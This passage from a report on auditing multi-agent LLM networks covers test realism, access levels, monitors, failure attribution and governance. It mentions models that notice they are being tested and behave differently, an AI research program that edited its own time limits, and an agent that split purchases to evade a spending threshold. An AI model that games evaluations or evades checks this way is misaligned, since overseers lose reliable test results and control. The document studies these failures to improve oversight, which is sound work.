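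Swarm results may apply widely because feedback can produce similar patterns in very different systems. Fromm puts foraging ants and market bubbles in the same category, and Bjerknes and Winfield expect the problem they identified to arise in any swarm where failures can outpace recovery. Language models provide some evidence for this view. De Marzo and colleagues used one short formula to describe how nine of their ten models followed the majority, and a 2007 theory of cascades closely predicted how far posts would spread among Baumann and Starnini's agents.

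In those experiments, however, the agents saw little more than counts of what others had done and chose between two options. The analogy is weaker when agents read one another's arguments, because influence then depends on which two models are interacting, as Laustsen and colleagues found. Agents with tools can also come up with new actions, as they did in Anthropic's job-queue experiment.

All this evidence is indirect because it comes from separate experiments with different tasks. A direct test would give robots and language-model agents the same task and the same fault, then compare how the two groups fail. Until someone runs such a test, swarm research is a better guide to which failures an auditor should test for than to how often those failures will occur.

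### From the test population to the deployed one

Language-model agents have a reality gap of their own, even though the auditor can test the same model that the owner uses. The differences lie in what surrounds the model and in what happens after the test:

- Prompts. Owners and users write their own instructions. In Willis and colleagues' experiment, changing one word for cooperation to another produced noticeably different strategies.
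- Tools. A test server may return errors faster than the real one or word them differently, and either could change how agents retry.
- Users. People may send most of their requests at the same hour or switch to whichever agent earns the most, which changes the load or the mixture.
- Updates. A provider may replace the model behind a service, so the population that passed may no longer exist a month later.

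A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. AI developers have reported signs of such recognition in their own models. An auditor cannot assume that agents have not noticed a test just because their written reasoning does not mention it, since that reasoning may be incomplete.

In a group, a few such agents can change the result. Suppose 60 agents share the server in the retry example, and 6 of them recognise the test and send no requests. The other 54 recover from a one-minute outage, so the population passes the test. In deployment all 60 send requests, and the same outage leads to a permanent overload. Copies of one model may well notice the same clue, and one agent that notices it could tell the rest.

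### Checking how realistic a test is

An auditor can borrow the idea of the robots that moved at random and run a few simple programs with fixed behaviour in both the test environment and the real one. If the programs' waiting times or error rates differ between the two, the test environment is inaccurate. If they match but the language-model agents behave differently, the cause is more likely the prompts, the users or the agents themselves.

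The auditor can also adapt Ligot and Birattari's method by repeating the test in many altered environments, with different delays, error messages, prompt wordings and amounts of other traffic. Their predictions for robots improved little beyond 30 to 50 variations. A population that passes in only some of the altered environments may still fail in use. The method is weaker for software because Ligot and Birattari tuned their changes to reproduce a known difference between simulation and reality, and an auditor may have no such example. If the real network has already had an incident, the auditor can check whether the test population reproduces it.

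To look for clues that give a test away, the auditor can mix records from the test with records from real use and ask a model to tell them apart. If the model's accuracy is well above 50%, the agents could probably tell too. Accuracy near 50% is reassuring, but the agents may still notice something the model missed.

Comparing a test with the real system only on the outcomes of normal operation can miss the errors that matter most. For example, a server that handles 1,000 requests a minute is not overloaded in normal operation by 55 agents, whether each sends 9 requests a minute or 9.2. The failure rate is zero in both the test and the real system, yet only one of them recovers from an outage. To find the difference, the auditor has to compare the quantities that determine the tipping point, such as how many requests each agent sends and how it responds to an error.

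## Auditing a network that is already running

Once a network is in use, the population that the auditor tested begins to change as users add and remove agents and providers update the models behind them. A loosely coupled network may have no overall owner, in which case nobody has to tell the auditor about these changes.

An update can invalidate an earlier result without changing normal traffic. In the retry example, the permanent overload began at 56 agents. Suppose a new model version replaces each failed request with three requests instead of two. The overload then begins at 38 agents, so the population of 50 that passed would now fail.

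### Levels of access

What an auditor can test depends on what the owners allow.

| Access | Tests it allows | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Checking group outcomes against a specification; comparing them with an earlier baseline; shuffling records | Finding out why agents acted as they did |
| Message logs, with the agents' instructions and inputs | Tracing errors from agent to agent; estimating how agents respond to their neighbours | Showing what would have happened otherwise |
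| Full replay of a copy | Solo runs, counterfactual runs, injected faults and searches for triggers | Conditions that the copy does not reproduce |
| Permission to intervene | Limiting, pausing or rerouting live agents and measuring the effect | Tests too dangerous to run on real users |

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much access helps an investigator find the agent and the step that caused a failure. They collected 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which was a single agent with separate modules. Experts identified the responsible component and step in each run, and a language-model agent then searched the records for them:

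| Available to the search | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete records | 66% | 30% |
| Complete records and replay | 67% | 33% |

Replay led to the right step in only six more of the 220 failures. Replay matters more in a collective audit, which depends on solo runs.

The operator of a shared service can use the server's log to see every request that reaches it, whoever sent it, but cannot see what the agents write to one another elsewhere.

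### Staged testing under one owner

The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, published by the Gradient Institute, assumes that one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed. It covers six kinds of failure: errors that spread between agents, misunderstood messages, weaknesses shared by similar models, excessive agreement, wrong assumptions about other agents, and conflicting goals. Testing proceeds in four stages, each of which exposes the organisation to more possible harm:

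1. Simulation and probing. The agents face simplified problems of coordination and trade-offs.
2. Sandboxed testing. The conditions are realistic, but the agents cannot affect anything outside the test.
3. Pilot. The agents do real work on a small scale, with extra controls and human supervision.
4. Full deployment with monitoring. The organisation watches for known failures and gives people ways to report new ones.

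If the results of one stage contradict those of the stage before it, the organisation investigates before going further. To allow for errors in a simulation, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying its failure rate by a safety factor. With a factor of 5, a simulated rate of 1% becomes an estimated 5% in use. Choosing the factor takes judgement, and it should be larger for complex settings than for simple ones. Pilots can also mislead, because their extra supervision may prevent coordination problems that appear once it ends.

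A single owner has an advantage, as one of the report's invented examples shows. An inventory agent must keep products in stock, while a cash-flow agent must limit spending and introduces an approval threshold. The inventory agent responds by splitting its purchases into orders of $9,999, just below the threshold. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts. An auditor who can read all the orders and both agents' instructions can find the cause quickly.

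Much of this method fails when the agents have different owners. Simulation and sandboxed testing require copies of every agent, and a competitor is unlikely to hand over its agents' instructions and tools. The auditor can use stand-ins, but these widen the gap between the test and the real network. In a pilot, an owner can limit the number of its own agents but not anyone else's, so it cannot control the total exposure. Monitoring is still possible, but each owner sees only its own part of the network.

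### A record of work, responsibility and evidence

A message log shows what agents wrote, but often not what work remains, who is responsible for it or why an agent marked it as finished. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* proposes a record called iCORE that links these facts. It has three parts:

- The cooperation graph lists the agents' actions and what they produced, such as messages, code and tool results, and shows which later actions used them.
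- The obligation graph lists each piece of work, its assignee and its status, such as "blocked", "submitted" or "accepted".
- The audit map links the two graphs. For each change to a piece of work, it identifies the action that made the change and the evidence that supports it.

In iCORE, work becomes "accepted" only if the record contains evidence, such as a test result, that passes a check chosen in advance. An agent's report that it has tested a program is not enough, although it looks like finished work in a message log.

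iCORE gives each state of the work two scores. Soundness is the share of the work whose recorded claims all have valid evidence. Assignment stability is the share for which no other available agent would be better by more than a set margin. The overall quality score is the average of the two. If nine of ten equally important pieces of work are justified and seven are well assigned, quality is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8.

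A second component, iCORE-Audit, intervenes when evidence is missing, when another agent would do the work better, or when progress stalls. It asks an authorised agent to propose a repair, then scores the same pieces of work before and after the repair. Scoring the same pieces both times prevents an agent from raising the score by deleting difficult work.

The experiments used teams of three agents and introduced various faults. There were 540 controlled runs on six kinds of task and 108 runs on three of them with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. The table shows how well the teams completed the required work, on a scale from 0 to 1:

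| System | Controlled runs | Language-model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four simpler systems | 0.671 | 0.495 |
| iCORE, observation only | 0.638 | 0.356 |
| iCORE with interventions | 0.789 | 0.667 |

Teams improved when iCORE-Audit acted on the full record, but keeping the record did not help by itself. The simpler systems did not get comparable interventions, so the experiment does not show whether acting on a simpler record would have worked as well.

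iCORE also assumes cooperative agents that work on one task and a list of agents fixed before the start. It would need changes for a network that strangers can join. Even then, it could miss a group failure. Pricing agents could complete every assigned task with good evidence and still keep prices high, so an auditor would have to track a group-level variable as well.

### Checking events against rules during operation

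In runtime verification, a program called a monitor checks events against written rules while the system runs. The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing* describes one example, RV4JaCa, which adds a monitoring layer to a multi-agent system so developers don't have to build the checks into each agent. In a demonstration on allocating hospital beds, the layer controlled the flow of dialogue between the agents and a human user to prevent changes of topic that could disrupt the agents' reasoning.

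In the retry example, a monitor on the server could compare the number of failed requests with the tipping value. With 56 agents, the failures during the outage exceed that value by only 8. If the monitor blocks the replacements for nine of them, the backlog clears within ten minutes. If the monitor acts only after the recovery deadline, ten minutes after the outage, it can still record the failure, but to stop it, it would have to block the replacements for about 8,200 failed requests.

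A monitor can enforce only the rules that someone has written. Reid and colleagues describe an automated research program, The AI Scientist, whose experiments sometimes exceeded their time limits. The program tried to edit the code to extend the limits instead of making the experiments faster. Its designers could have blocked such edits, but had not foreseen them. The Alan Turing Institute warns that agents may develop new patterns of interaction after testing, so the rules need regular review.

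### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

When a monitor reports a failure, someone has to find its cause. Researchers call this failure attribution. They measure a method's step accuracy, which is how often it finds the exact step that caused the failure, and its agent accuracy, which is how often it finds the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that agent accuracy is less demanding because a method can pick the wrong step and still identify the right agent.

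*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) presents a method that first estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checks whether the agent used that information correctly. In one failed run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. Tracing only where the information came from would lead back to the program, which had made no error.

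Guo and colleagues compared eight methods on 1,228 failed runs, without giving them the correct answers to the tasks. BLADE had the best average results:

| Source of the runs | Type of failure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted system | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Injected | 84.0% | 80.9% |
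| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Injected | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Injected | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Average | | 66.8% | 57.6% |

The hand-crafted system in the first row is also based on Magentic-One, a team of agents with fixed roles. BLADE found the right step in 81% of its injected failures but only 31% of its natural ones. The two sets may also differ in other ways, such as their tasks, but an auditor should not expect results on injected failures to carry over to real incidents.

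Failure-attribution methods are generally weak at locating the step responsible for a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that every method it compared was markedly less accurate at identifying the step than at identifying the agent. Chen and colleagues used different runs from BLADE's and gave the search the correct answers, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

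Even experts disagree about what caused a failure. When Chen and colleagues' experts worked independently, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several reasonable explanations and that sampling a model's answer repeatedly can reveal them.

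Which error gets blamed for a failure also depends on how the cause is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and another, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Guo and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the failure, which here is the invented fact. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the check failed.

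### When no single agent is to blame

These methods assume that at least one agent made a mistake. In the retry example, all 56 agents follow the same rule and stay within their limits. Removing any one of them would prevent the overload, so a counterfactual test identifies all 56 as equally decisive. With 60 agents, the overload would still happen if any one were removed, so the same test identifies none. The useful finding is that too many agents with this retry rule share one server.

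Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Who governs the swarm?* that people authorise their agents to make individual deals, but nobody authorises the going prices and standard terms that result from thousands of deals. Those prices and terms still limit what each person's agent can obtain.

The people affected may not notice any harm either. Baronchelli describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold items for 69 employees. Some runs randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. The same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one, yet people with the weaker model rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger model did. An audit that relied on complaints would probably have missed the difference.

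Agency law mostly concerns one person acting for another. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) uses it to identify possible problems with AI agents, then looks for solutions in software design. This approach works better for an agent that exceeds its authority than for a group whose members all stay within theirs.

Another possibility is to treat the group itself as an agent. *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026) introduces the philosopher's idea that companies and states are best understood as agents with goals. A closely organised team of AI agents might fit this description. But 56 customers' agents that happen to share a server have no common goal and no assets to pay compensation with.

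Negligence depends instead on whether someone should have foreseen the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US law, argues that developers should not escape responsibility for personal injuries just because an AI agent caused them in a novel or obscure way. If courts accept this, a published audit could matter legally, because a company that knew about a group failure could hardly call it unforeseeable.

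### Who could order an audit

A single owner can order an audit of its own network. For robot swarms, Winfield and colleagues propose a governance board with the power to require changes. Its members would include the operations leader, people affected by the swarm and independent experts, one of whom would chair it. The board would have direct access to operating data and would monitor new swarms especially closely. After a serious accident, it would appoint independent investigators to find out what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat.

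When the agents in a network have many owners, an auditor first has to know which agents are involved. Reid and colleagues point to proposals for agent infrastructure that include identifiers linked to a responsible party, certificates for tested agents and ways to reverse harmful actions. An identifier would let an investigator match one agent's actions across several companies' logs. It would not show why the agent acted, and agents without identifiers could still take part unless the shared services blocked them.

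Companies would also have to share incident records. Winfield and colleagues want investigators to examine near misses as well as accidents, citing strong evidence from aviation that this improves safety. In a network of software agents, a near miss might be an overload that ended just before the deadline. One company may see only a few slow requests, while the combined records show that the whole network almost failed.

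Test markets could reveal some problems earlier. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify agent markets by whether they were designed deliberately and how separate they are from the human economy. They expect a vast market to arise without a plan and affect the human economy directly. In a deliberately designed, well-separated market, an auditor could watch different owners' agents trade before their prices affected real buyers. The owners would still have to enter the versions of their agents that they meant to deploy.

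In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue for putting as much effort into the environments that agents share as into the agents themselves. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten keep fishing and return with the only catch. If nothing changes, more boats may ignore the next warning, much as selfish strategies spread in Willis and colleagues' simulations. Training more agents to respect the warning would help, but would not remove the advantage of ignoring it.

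Bariach and Law define unruly swarms as populations whose behaviour cannot be predicted by aligning agents individually. Some group behaviour can be predicted from single agents, as Baumann and Starnini's cascades were, but the case for changing the environment applies to both kinds. The owner of a server can limit retries without knowing who runs the agents. Similarly, the trading halt in the Flash Crash did not require knowing which program was responsible.

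Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer several institutions with different powers, as in financial markets. A platform could then require audits as a condition of access, while a regulator could demand records from several platforms at once.

### What the law requires

Current law mostly regulates individual systems and the companies behind them. The EU AI Act became law in August 2024. Winfield and colleagues expect it to apply to robot swarms and to class some of them as high-risk. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, build in automatic logging, make human oversight possible, monitor the systems in use and report serious incidents. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December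 2027 and August 2028.

Article 72 of the Act comes closest to requiring a collective audit. Where relevant, a provider's monitoring of a high-risk system must cover how that system interacts with other AI systems. But each provider has this duty only for its own system, and the Act makes nobody responsible for a network of agents from many providers. A team of agents that one company sells as a single product could count as one system. Agents that book tables or set shop prices will usually not be high-risk.

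Competition law has a similar gap. Sellers who charge similar high prices generally don't break it unless they agree or coordinate on those prices. If pricing agents reach high prices without communicating, an audit may show that buyers are paying more but not that anyone broke the law.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

An audit that collects agents' messages may expose private information. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can pass personnel or legal records to parts of a company that should not have them, and a central log would gather such leaks in one place. Many tests of collective behaviour do not need the messages. An auditor can detect the retry overload using only the numbers of new, repeated and failed requests each minute. Tracing a cause is harder without the content. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs from the records, the search found the right step in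 19% of cases instead of 30%. One compromise is to monitor counts routinely and open the messages only after a failure.

Owners may also refuse to reveal their agents' instructions and models. An owner could instead run a standard test privately and report how its agents respond, for example how many requests they send after an error. The auditor could check the report against the shared server's log, which would make false reports easier to detect. Only an independent auditor should see the results for pricing agents, because competitors who learned how one another's agents respond could use that information to keep prices high.

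The cost of an audit depends on the test. Guo and colleagues estimate that their method used about $1.90 of computing to analyse all 1,228 failed runs, not counting the work of recording the runs and checking the answers. The method checked only 13% to 23% as many exchanges as an exhaustive search, yet did at least as well on three of the four sets compared. Full reruns cost far more because every agent has to call its model throughout. An owner can save them for changes that could move a tipping point, such as a model update or rapid growth in the number of agents.
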